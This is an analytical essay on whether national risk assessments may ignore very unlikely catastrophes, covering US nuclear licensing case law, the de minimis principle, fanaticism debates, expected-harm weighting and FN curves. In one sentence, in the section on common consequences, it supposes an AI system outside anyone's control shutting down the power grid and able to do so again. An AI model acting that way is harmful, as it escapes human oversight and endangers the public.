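After the 11 September 2001 attacks, residents near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study what terrorists could do to a planned storage site for spent fuel. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that the risk could not be determined, that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) did not require worst-case analysis, and that security secrets did not belong in a public process.

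Judge Thomas (2006) rejected this reasoning for the Ninth Circuit in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The judge wrote that analysts do not need a numerical probability to work out how terrorists might attack, where the site is vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. The NRC already did such work when planning security for its plants. The judge also found it difficult to reconcile the NRC's "top to bottom" security review with its position that attacks were remote and speculative as a matter of law.

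The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result in 1988, in a case about a military communications network. Opponents argued that the network would make nuclear war more likely and would be a primary target in one. The court called both claims "remote and highly speculative", so the Air Force did not have to discuss nuclear war. The court's test gave no extra weight to severity, although a nuclear war would kill far more people than an attack on a fuel store.

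Three years after the Diablo Canyon ruling, the Third Circuit disagreed with it. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant. Judge Roth (2009), in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's action. The court found no such relationship between renewing the licence and an attack, which could succeed only if a criminal carried it out and the agencies responsible for stopping it failed. It also noted that the NRC has no authority over the airspace above a plant.

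This test mainly concerns who is responsible, so it can exclude a danger that is fairly likely. That makes sense for a licensing decision, since other agencies deal with hijacked aircraft, but it would make little sense for a national risk assessment, which has to consider floods and foreign attacks that the government did nothing to cause.

Roth gave another reason that would be more relevant to national planners. The NRC had already concluded that sabotage would do no more damage than a severe accident, which it had studied, and New Jersey had produced no evidence to the contrary. British officials similarly leave out scenarios whose consequences would resemble those of a more likely risk. Both arguments require at least a rough estimate of the excluded scenario's consequences.

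### When an agency may skip the consequences

The clearest rule came from a dispute over spent nuclear fuel, which plants keep in deep pools of water. If the water drained away, the fuel could catch fire. In 2010 the NRC extended the time for which it considered storage at a plant safe, from 30 to 60 years after the plant's licence ends. It judged pool fires very unlikely and did not examine their consequences.

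In a suit brought by several states, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in 2012 that an agency must generally examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences (FindLaw, *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The agency may leave out the consequences only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its effective probability is zero. The court rejected the states' argument that any higher probability required a full impact statement, because an agency might weigh probability and consequences together and reasonably conclude that the expected harm was insignificant.

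Suppose a fire has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion of damage. Its expected cost is $100,000 a year, which an agency might decide is small. But the agency must first estimate the damage. Under the British rule of 2019, officials could have left out an accident with the same probability without estimating its damage.

The judges also rejected two arguments that a danger was negligible. The NRC had "reasonable assurance" that a permanent underground store would be available when necessary, although the government had abandoned its only planned site. The judges thought this assurance still left a chance of failure too large to ignore. The NRC had also argued from the little harm to health that earlier leaks from the pools had done. The judges replied that luck or local conditions might explain this, so the earlier leaks were little evidence about leaks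 in the coming decades.

The 2012 ruling left the meaning of "effectively zero" to judgement. An NRC licensing board had earlier dismissed one accident scenario for a fuel pool at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina as remote and speculative. Courts usually defer to such technical findings if the agency explains them. The cutoff can therefore vary between agencies, but an agency that applies it must give its reasons in public, where opponents can challenge them.

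### What applies now

The sentence about low-probability catastrophes is no longer in force. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), issued by the White House Council on Environmental Quality, withdrew all of the council's NEPA rules from 11 April 2025. The council published the final version, unchanged, on 8 January 2026. The council had concluded that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and each agency now relies mainly on its own procedures.

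NEPA still requires agencies to address the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of their actions. Each agency's own procedures and the courts now determine whether an unlikely catastrophe counts as foreseeable. The change probably matters least for nuclear plants because, as the Third Circuit noted in 1989, the council's rules bound the NRC only where it had adopted them.

The Supreme Court has also given agencies more freedom to decide what to study. On 29 May 2025 it ruled 8–0 that a federal board did not have to consider the effects of separate oil projects when it approved a railway in Utah, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should not "micromanage" agencies' choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness", as the ABA Journal reported. This reasoning makes it harder to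 challenge an agency for leaving out an unlikely disaster, although the case did not concern one.

Under the council's current guidance, which is not binding, agencies need not analyse effects outside their regulatory authority, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*. Roth's decision on terrorist attacks relied on a similar idea, so an agency that wants to leave out attacks now has a stronger position than in 2006.

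The D.C. Circuit applied the new standard to reactor accidents on 21 July 2026. When the NRC revised its general study of licence renewals, it called the environmental impact of severe accidents "small" because the consequences, weighted by their probability, were low. Environmental groups objected that the NRC had not properly counted the effects of ageing equipment and climate change on the chance of an accident.

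The judges upheld the NRC, according to FindLaw's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC's new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than its cautious 1996 estimates, which it had already considered small. The other factors it counted raised the risk only four- or fivefold. The NRC called the drop from the 1996 estimates a decrease of "more than 10,000 percent", but a risk cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, and the correct figure is about 99 per cent.

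The judges distinguished the 2012 ruling, rather than treating it as obsolete, on the ground that the NRC had this time studied both the likelihood and the consequences of severe accidents. An agency can apparently still lose if it doesn't study the consequences at all, but once it has estimated them, the courts will seldom question how it weighs them against the probability.

### An assessment defined by severity

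In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of that year's defence legislation, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could seriously harm human civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. The Act defined these risks by their severity and required the department to list even very unlikely ones. The department had to give the likelihood separately from the consequences where credible estimates were feasible. The Act also required a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

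The research organisation RAND published the resulting assessment in 2024. It covered asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and artificial intelligence. RAND concluded that the overall risk of a global catastrophe had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It warned that AI could amplify other dangers on the list, including nuclear war and pandemics.

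Large asteroids show how much this approach differs from a probability cutoff. An asteroid about ten kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, a thousand times less often than the British cutoff allows. Under the Act, the possible harm was enough to put asteroids on the list, and analysts could consider the low probability afterwards.

### Evidence as an alternative to probability

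The 1986 rule suggests another way to choose scenarios: asking whether there is credible evidence that a catastrophe could happen. This helps when experts' estimates range from one in a hundred to one in a million, because officials would not have to pick a number before deciding whether to study the danger. They could ask whether anyone had described a plausible cause and supported it with accepted scientific methods.

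Such a test might have helped before Covid-19, when the British scenario for a new disease assumed at most 100 deaths. Officials could have accepted SARS as credible evidence that a much larger outbreak was possible without agreeing on how likely one was, and would then have had to examine its potential effects. A duty to report minority views might also have brought in the experts who expected a worse outbreak.

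An evidence test can miss the dangers of a new technology if scientists have not yet agreed on how to study it. Officials could then use "pure conjecture" as an excuse for ignoring them, much as they can use a guessed probability. The 1986 rule reduced this problem by accepting theoretical approaches as well as observations and by requiring agencies to disclose what they did not know, but officials still had to decide which theories were credible.

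An evidence test is also less predictable than a numerical cutoff. The Ninth and Third Circuits reached opposite conclusions from similar information about terrorism, though partly because they disagreed about causation. Bad judgements would be harder to correct in Britain, because the full risk assessment is classified. For the test to work there, the government would probably have to show independent experts the excluded scenarios and the reasons for excluding them.

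A more practical worry is that the list could grow long, since scientists can describe credible causes for many disasters. Officials could keep it short by applying the evidence test only to catastrophes worse than any already in the assessment, because existing plans cover those catastrophes least.

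## Arguments for ignoring very small probabilities

A list of national risks can't include everything, and one old proposal is to leave out risks with very small probabilities. Under the *de minimis principle*, a decision-maker may ignore a risk that is small enough, or at least treat it very differently from other risks.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguished two versions of the principle. The philosopher Martin Peterson judged smallness by probability alone, however severe the harm. The risk analyst Joseph Fiksel judged it by expected value, so a rare event could still count if the harm was great enough. Britain's cutoff of one chance in 100,000 a year is based on probability alone, like Peterson's version.

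Lundgren and Stefánsson also distinguished ignoring a risk from accepting it, much as an admission cutoff differs from an acceptance limit. Someone who applies the de minimis principle leaves the risk out of even the analysis before the decision.

### From gambling to regulation

In the early eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands on heads. The prize starts at 2 coins and doubles with every further toss. The player has a 1 in 2 chance of winning 2 coins, a 1 in 4 chance of winning 4, a 1 in 8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one coin to the average winnings, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) recounts that Bernoulli's solution was to ignore the very improbable prizes.

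The French naturalist Buffon later put a number on "very improbable". A man of 56 had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on any given day, and sensible men of that age did not worry about it. Buffon concluded that people could ignore anything less likely and treat its opposite as a "moral certainty". His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily chances of death for a man of 47 and a man of 37, because he thought nobody would worry about that difference.

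American writers on regulation took up the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, when agencies had to decide which traces of chemicals and radiation to control. In 1979 Cyril Comar proposed that regulators ignore, for the time being, most risks below about 1 in 100,000 a year, and Chris Whipple edited a book on the subject in 1987. Comar's figure matches the British cutoff, but chemical regulators usually consider the risk to one person rather than the chance of a national disaster. Agencies required by law to weigh costs were often ignoring small risks already, and a threshold would have made the practice official.

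### Limited attention

Officials have limited time, and each entry in a national risk assessment takes time to prepare and to update for later editions. A longer list also makes it harder for ministers to see what matters most. Work on very rare scenarios is the least likely to prove useful, so officials should leave them out.

Witnesses to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee agreed that long lists of risks are a problem. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, said that the public register had grown to 38 risks by 2020 and was not "much guide to prioritising resources". David Blagden, who studies security policy, thought that officials kept adding risks or broadening categories because they did not want to be proven wrong. Officials are more likely to be blamed for leaving out a disaster that happens than for listing one that doesn't. A fixed probability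 cutoff gives them a defensible reason to refuse additions.

However, the argument supports keeping the list short without showing that probability should decide what is on it. Officials could shorten it just as well by dropping frequent emergencies that do little harm. A cutoff may also save less work than expected, because somebody has to estimate a scenario's probability before excluding it, and for a novel danger that may be the hardest part of the assessment. Lundgren and Stefánsson argued that to know whether a risk is negligible, a decision-maker has to consider it together with all the other risks that the same people face, now and later, and that nobody has the information to do so.

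Defenders can reply that rough screening is enough. Officials can dismiss an alien invasion without knowing whether its probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Terje Aven and a co-author, Seif, defended the principle on practical grounds, calling it "meaningful and useful" for handling risk. A crude rule can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If tiny risks generally cost much more to remove than larger ones, a regulator who ignores them will often make the same choices as one who carefully compares costs and benefits.

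The reply works when a scenario's probability is far below the cutoff for obvious reasons. It doesn't work for a new technology whose estimated risk might lie on either side of the cutoff, because officials would have to study the technology to find out which side it is on, so the cutoff wouldn't spare them the study.

### Common consequences

British planners already prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A rare disaster that would cause the same power cut as a severe storm therefore arguably needs no separate entry in the risk assessment, because the entry would take up time without changing any plan.

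The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the Lords committee that disruptive events often have very similar knock-on consequences, and suggested that officials start with these and work backwards. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, described tests in which 40 per cent of failures in the electricity system caused failures in services that depend on it. Since many emergencies can interrupt the electricity supply, a plan for losing it is useful whatever the cause. It may even help with a cause that is on no list of risks because nobody has thought of it.

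But a plan for a familiar consequence may fail if several consequences happen at once. The committee warned that severe space weather could disable satellite navigation, communications, the internet and power supplies for weeks. Britain has plans for power cuts, but a hospital's generator needs fuel, and the fuel company needs working communications to deliver it. Other catastrophes would have consequences that are unlike any on the list, such as the worldwide loss of harvests after a huge volcanic eruption.

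Planning for a disaster's consequences also does little to prevent it. Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the committee that officials used the national assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but less consistently for prevention. Preventing a disaster requires studying its cause, which can also affect the response. Engineers repairing the grid after a storm can assume that the storm will pass. If an AI system outside anyone's control had shut down the grid and could do so again, they would first need a way to stop it.

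Officials could meet these objections by selecting scenarios for what they would add to the plans. They would include any scenario whose consequences differ from the others' in kind or scale, or whose cause needs its own precautions. The 2019 British criteria already allowed officials to leave out a scenario that resembled a more likely one. The common-consequences argument supports that rule, but not a minimum probability.

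### Fanaticism

A more philosophical argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which people weigh each possible outcome by its probability.

1. The importance of a possible outcome is its value, good or bad, multiplied by its probability.
2. There is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.
3. Any chance above zero, however small, can therefore outweigh any ordinary gain or loss if enough is at stake.
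4. It is absurd to let such tiny chances decide what to do.
5. People can avoid this by ignoring chances below some threshold.

Philosophers call the view in the third step *fanaticism*. The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying. But unless he is completely sure, the stranger can keep raising the promise until the expected gain is worth more than ten livres.

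Kosonen also discussed a version by the philosopher Dylan Balfour that is closer to a government's work. A man in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable within two years. He says the brewery that makes a certain ale is developing vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. A finance ministry that took every such story seriously could spend its whole budget responding to them.

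Some philosophers accept fanaticism anyway. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) imagined a donor who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating enormously many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admitted that choosing the research seems wrong, but doubted that such intuitions are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people cannot tell one in a hundred from one in a million, their sense that one in a trillion is negligible may be weak evidence that it is.

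The alternatives to fanaticism also have strange results. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagined a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving ten years. He then offers a hundred years with the probability lowered by another 0.1 per cent, and so on. Each exchange seems worthwhile because it multiplies the years by ten for a slight extra risk. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

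Beckstead and Thomas showed that every theory must accept one of three unattractive results. It can be "reckless" and approve the whole series of exchanges, be "timid" and refuse one of them however great the improvement, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold makes a decision theory timid. Suppose a government has to choose between a 1 in 99,000 annual chance of an accident that kills ten people and a 1 in 101,000 annual chance of one that kills everyone in the country. If it treats chances below 1 in 100,000 as zero, it will prefer the second. Beckstead and Thomas thought this timidity especially hard to defend when the outcomes are harms.

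*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences should not be circular. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that people who ignore small probabilities need a way to tell the troublesome cases from the harmless ones, and that any such procedure either gives fanatical answers or leads to circular preferences.

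Pascal could also resist the mugger without a threshold. He could trust the stranger less as the promise grows. If his trust falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, a bigger promise never makes the offer more attractive. Alternatively, he could reject the second step and hold that value has an upper limit, though this also has a drawback. Kosonen pointed out that with such a limit, saving some very large number of people for certain would be better than almost certainly saving any greater number.

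Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support a cutoff close to the British one. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends ignoring small probabilities, sets his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row. The British figure is about 20 billion times higher. A government concerned only with its present population hardly faces the problem, because a disaster can kill at most everyone in the country, and a small enough chance of that is always negligible.

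The problem returns if officials count all the people who might live in the future. But Kosonen concluded that ignoring tiny probabilities would not justify ignoring the risk of human extinction, because estimates of its total probability this century exceed any reasonable threshold.

Also, the argument shows only that Pascal would be foolish to hand over money. He could still look into the story by having a short conversation with the brewery. Officials who investigate an alarming story and find no evidence for it can dismiss it without a numerical rule. Nobody could check every such story, but that is again the problem of limited attention.

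### Dividing a risk into pieces

The probability that officials assign to a risk depends on how they choose to describe it. Under the British rule, they would exclude each of twenty accident mechanisms with an annual chance of 1 in 400,000, although the combined annual chance is about 1 in 20,000. This *partition problem* affects rules about what to assess as well as rules about how to act. Kosonen gave the extreme example of an asteroid strike between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055. Even a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance has only about a 1 in 9 million chance of happening in any given hour, so a detailed enough description can put any risk below a threshold.

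Officials can also overlook a large total risk by dividing up the people exposed to it. Suppose a chemical gives everyone exposed to it a one in a million chance of a fatal cancer. In a town of 10,000 people, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it kills anybody, and the council might reasonably ignore it. If 70 million people are exposed and every council reasons in this way, the country ignores about 70 deaths. Lundgren and Stefánsson used a similar case to argue that applying a threshold locally can lead officials to treat a virtually certain death as negligible. A national assessment would count the chemical's effects across all towns, but it could still ignore many separate causes of death that each fall below the threshold and together pose a large risk.

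One solution is to group outcomes by how bad they are. Officials would estimate the probability that any cause kills at least a million people, counting all twenty mechanisms. Dutch analysts partly do this by estimating the likelihood of a cluster of similar scenarios. But if the categories are broad enough, almost every catastrophe belongs to one above the cutoff, so the cutoff excludes almost nothing.

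### Choosing the period

Buffon's threshold was a daily probability. If a man of 56 really had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying every day, he would have about a 3.6 per cent chance of dying within a year. He could sensibly ignore the daily risk when planning his afternoon, even though the yearly risk would matter when he wrote his will.

National cutoffs have the same horizon problem, since a scenario may fall below the cutoff over one year but exceed it over a longer period. Officials can avoid inconsistency by converting every probability to the same period, but they still have to decide how long that period should be.

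This becomes more serious when officials exclude the same risk repeatedly. Suppose they leave a scenario with an annual chance of 1 in 150,000 out of every edition for fifty years. Although they ignore a very small risk each time, they leave the country unprepared for a disaster with about a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening over the whole period.

A defender of the cutoff could answer that ordinary risks also accumulate over fifty years, so the longer period does not make the rare scenario more urgent relative to them. That is a good reason not to move the scenario up the list, but a weaker reason never to study it. The country faces the risk every year, and officials would pay most of the cost of a study only once because they can reuse much of it in later editions.

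### Where to put the line

Any exact cutoff is hard to justify. Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is a thousandth of a per cent higher. Proposed cutoffs also vary enormously. Some writers on technological risk have called probabilities below 1 in 10,000 negligible, as Buffon did, while Monton's threshold is 200 billion times lower.

Peterson considered and rejected two ways of setting a less arbitrary cutoff. One is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks are serious, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Also, some man-made risks have no natural equivalent.

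Another proposal is to ignore a risk if scientists could never detect whether it had done any harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed what is wrong with this by comparing substances that each add half a percentage point to people's risk of death. Doctors can identify the victims if the risk was close to zero before, but if it was already 10 per cent, the extra deaths can't be distinguished from normal variation, even though the substance does just as much harm.

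Peterson himself answered that the limit is vague. People cannot say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain, but they can recognise clear examples of each, and the same may be true of negligible and serious risks. Monton similarly lets each person choose a threshold, within reason.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) proposed ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) gave three arguments against this version too.

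Probability cutoffs can be criticized as arbitrary whether they determine which risks officials assess or which they act on, but this objection is not always damaging. Speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, and they work because driving at 71 miles an hour is treated much like driving at 69. A cutoff for which scenarios to assess, however, can lead officials to treat two almost identical scenarios entirely differently. They could reduce this problem by giving a scenario just below the cutoff a shorter study instead of none.

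### Treating a small chance as zero

Some objections to ignoring very small probabilities apply only to a rule about how to act. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagined a committee choosing between two playground paints that are alike except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee counts that tiny risk as zero, it has to call the paints equally good, although the other paint is plainly safer.

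The committee could use tiny risks to break ties, and it would then choose the safer paint. But Kosonen showed that in more complicated cases, a person who follows this rule may prefer an option that would never turn out better than the alternative and would turn out worse in some circumstances.

People who ignore small chances may also reverse their decisions in predictable and costly ways. Suppose a volcano has an even chance of becoming active and, if active, a 1 in 60,000 chance of causing a disaster. The overall chance of disaster is 1 in 120,000, so a government that ignores anything below 1 in 100,000 sells its emergency equipment for a small sum. If the volcano becomes active, the chance rises above the threshold, and the government has to buy the equipment back. It knew from the start that it would want the equipment in that case, which is the only one where the equipment could be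 useful. Kosonen described related cases in which someone pays for something they could have kept for free.

Officials who merely leave a scenario off a list have not made any of these mistakes, since they have not claimed that its probability is zero. But they come close to making them if nobody else studies the scenario. For example, a planner might be choosing between two food stockpiles that cost the same, only one of which would also protect people after a huge volcanic eruption. If nobody had ever assessed the eruption, the planner might not notice that advantage.

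Ignoring small chances can also go wrong when many people do it at once. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Each of many defence systems has only a tiny chance of stopping it, but if enough of them fire, one will almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance that their own system will make the difference, nobody fires.

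## Weighing a risk by its severity

The main alternative to ignoring small probabilities is to multiply each one by the harm it would bring. *Expected harm* is the probability of an outcome times the size of the harm, summed over all the possible outcomes. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a leak that kills 10 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collapse that kills 2,000. Its expected harm is:

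10/1,000 + 2,000/10,000 = 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 deaths a year

The collapse is a tenth as likely as the leak but contributes about 95 per cent of the total. That total is a long-run average and not a forecast, because in almost every year the dam kills nobody.

Multiplication is the simplest form of *severity-weighted assessment*, which covers any method where a larger possible harm earns attention at a lower probability. It can reverse the result of a cutoff:

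| Scenario | Annual chance | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Result under a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 200 | 500 | 2.5 | kept |
| B | 1 in 200,000 | 20 million | 100 | dropped |

B's expected harm is 40 times A's, but the cutoff excludes B and would still exclude it even if B killed everyone in the country. A ranking by expected harm would place B above A unless B's probability fell below 1 in 8 million a year.

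### What the matrix loses

Suppose British officials included B anyway. A has about a 2.5 per cent chance of happening over five years, which gives it a likelihood score of 3, and its impact score is 4. B scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

Under the Cabinet Office's 2019 method, officials had to judge whether generic plans were enough for severe but less likely risks such as B. The matrix is little help to them. A scenario with 1,001 deaths and an annual chance of 1 in 100,000 has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. For one with 20 million deaths and an annual chance of 1 in 2,500, the expected toll is 8,000. Both belong in B's square, although the second has 800,000 times as many expected deaths. Within a square near the middle of the matrix, expected deaths can differ only about 25-fold.

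In the 2026 matrix, for example, the UK government put a pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure in the same square, with the top impact score of 5 and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) therefore named the two together as the most severe risks facing the country. Water failure had just moved up to a 5 because officials found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. The pandemic scenario in the 2023 register, described in the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, assumed up to 840,000 deaths, about 840 times the threshold for the top score. Both risks may well deserve a 5, but the score cannot show how far either exceeds the threshold.

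### Extending the scale

Hilton argued in 2021 that the impact scale makes the largest risks look smaller than they are, because its top level covers everything over 1,000 deaths or £10 billion. The scale has apparently not changed since. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a "moderate" impact in 2026 still means up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds.

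Hilton estimated that Covid-19 would score 7 or 8 and the financial crisis of 2008–09 would score 7 if the scale continued upward, with about five times the deaths and ten times the cost at each step. The table extends the scale far enough to include scenario B.

| Extended score | Deaths | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | £10–100 billion | an accident that kills 1,500 people |
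| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | £100 billion–£1 trillion | |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | £1–10 trillion | the 2008–09 financial crisis, by cost |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | over £10 trillion | Covid-19 in Britain by November 2021, by deaths |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | | the 2023 pandemic scenario |
| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million | | a disaster that kills five million |
| 11 | 15.6–78 million | | scenario B |

Likelihood bands also rise by a factor of five, so adding a scenario's impact and likelihood scores roughly ranks it by expected deaths. Officials plot the scores without adding them, but the sums show the cap's effect. On the official matrix, A gets 4 + 3 = 7 and B gets 5 + 1 = 6. If both scales continued in the same pattern, B would score 11 for impact and −1 for likelihood, and its total of 10 would put it above A.

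A longer scale would worsen a problem that is hard to notice on the short one. Because costs rise faster than deaths, each step doubles the amount of money the scale equates with one death. At the top of score 1, £10 million corresponds to 8 deaths, or £1.25 million each. The figure is £10 million each at the top of score 4, and would be £80 million at the top of an extended score 7. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for its inspectors, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Adding more steps would therefore increasingly favour dangers to life over dangers to the economy, which officials might want but should choose deliberately.

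### Frequency-number curves

Safety engineers have a graph that does not need a top score. A *frequency-number curve*, or FN curve, shows the annual chance of an accident that kills at least N people, for every value of N. Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph, so that the tolerable chance falls as the number of deaths rises. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula:

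F(N) ≤ C / N^α

F(N) is the annual chance of N or more deaths, C is the highest tolerable chance of at least one death, and α is the slope. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, it must be 100 times rarer.

The Dutch guideline for a chemical plant or similar site uses C = 1/1,000 and a slope of 2. Local authorities may approve a site whose risk is above the line, but they must justify accepting any risk, even one below it.

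The British regulator HSE proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its annual chance is over 1 in 5,000. HSE took this limit from the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and ministers judged it just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. Later guidance for inspectors, since withdrawn, drew a line with a slope of 1 through that single point.

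| Deaths, at least | Dutch guideline | British line, extended from 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch limit is 10,000 times stricter than the British one. The practical difference is smaller, because the British limit marks the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and operators must usually do better. Both are acceptance limits for a single site, so a government could not simply use them to decide which risks to include in a national assessment. HSE warned that its own figure might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

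The slope determines how much of the expected harm may come from large accidents. With a slope of 1, accidents that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people are ten times rarer than those that kill 100 to 1,000, but each kills ten times as many people. The two groups contribute equally, so engineers call this slope risk-neutral. With a slope of 2, the larger accidents may contribute only a tenth as much as the smaller ones.

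Engineers disagree about whether the slope should be steeper than 1. Høj notes that a steeper line treats one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each, and asks whether this is rational. It may be rational if the large accident does further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a town's economy. Regulators have been inconsistent. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* cites legal guidance that safety decisions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", but the guidance for inspectors favoured using expected deaths alone because research had cast doubt on the extra weighting. In the Netherlands, according to *How safe is safe enough?*, the rules for industrial sites give extra weight to large death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences do not.

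A limit line can also give odd results, whatever its slope. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) discusses this criticism. Suppose a site can have only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people and has an annual chance of 1 in 90,000. The site exceeds the extended British line, although its expected harm is only 0.011 deaths a year. Another site can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve stays just under the line. This site passes, although its expected harm is about 0.075 deaths a year, almost seven times as much.

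A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences avoided the line by including the extra weight in a single number. It added three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly toll varies, to the expected deaths. This gives 2.5 + 3 × 35, or about 108, for A and 100 + 3 × 44,700, or about 134,000, for B. B is 40 times worse than A by expected deaths alone, but over 1,200 times worse by this measure. The ranking of rare catastrophes therefore depends heavily on a multiplier that somebody has to choose.

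### Sunstein's precautionary principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long opposed the strong precautionary principle, under which regulators must act against any possible harm. Precautions carry risks too, so the principle can forbid both acting and not acting. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he defended a narrower rule for the worst disasters.

In the mildest version of this approach, regulators give a catastrophe the full weight of its expected harm, however unlikely it is. They include secondary losses, such as deaths that follow when hospitals, trade and government break down. A more demanding version adds a margin of safety, much as a household pays more for fire insurance than its average loss from fires. When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thought regulators might sometimes focus on avoiding the worst case, after considering the cost and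 any new dangers the precautions would create.

Under the mild version, officials would have to estimate scenario B's death toll before dismissing it. The insurance version would justify spending somewhat more than B's expected harm suggests. It doesn't specify how much more, so two governments could follow it and prepare very differently.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

Expected harm can also be hard to calculate when the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity rises. Suppose the annual chance of a disaster that kills at least a million people is 1 in 10,000, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes it only three times rarer. A disaster that kills at least ten million then has a chance of 1 in 30,000, and one that kills at least 100 million has a chance of 1 in 90,000. Each tenfold range of deaths adds about three times as much expected harm as the range below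 it. Statisticians call such a distribution *fat-tailed*. The total depends mainly on the largest disasters, which people know least about.

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). A simplified version of his argument follows.

1. Scientists have few observations of how the climate responds to very high levels of carbon dioxide, so they are unsure how much it will warm and also how wide their range of estimates should be.
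2. Uncertainty about the width of the range gives the distribution a fat tail, in which extreme warming is unlikely but not negligible.
3. Extreme warming could reduce people's consumption almost to nothing.
4. A further loss hurts more the poorer people already are, and this effect has no upper limit.
5. The expected loss is therefore infinite, and society should give up almost anything now to reduce it.

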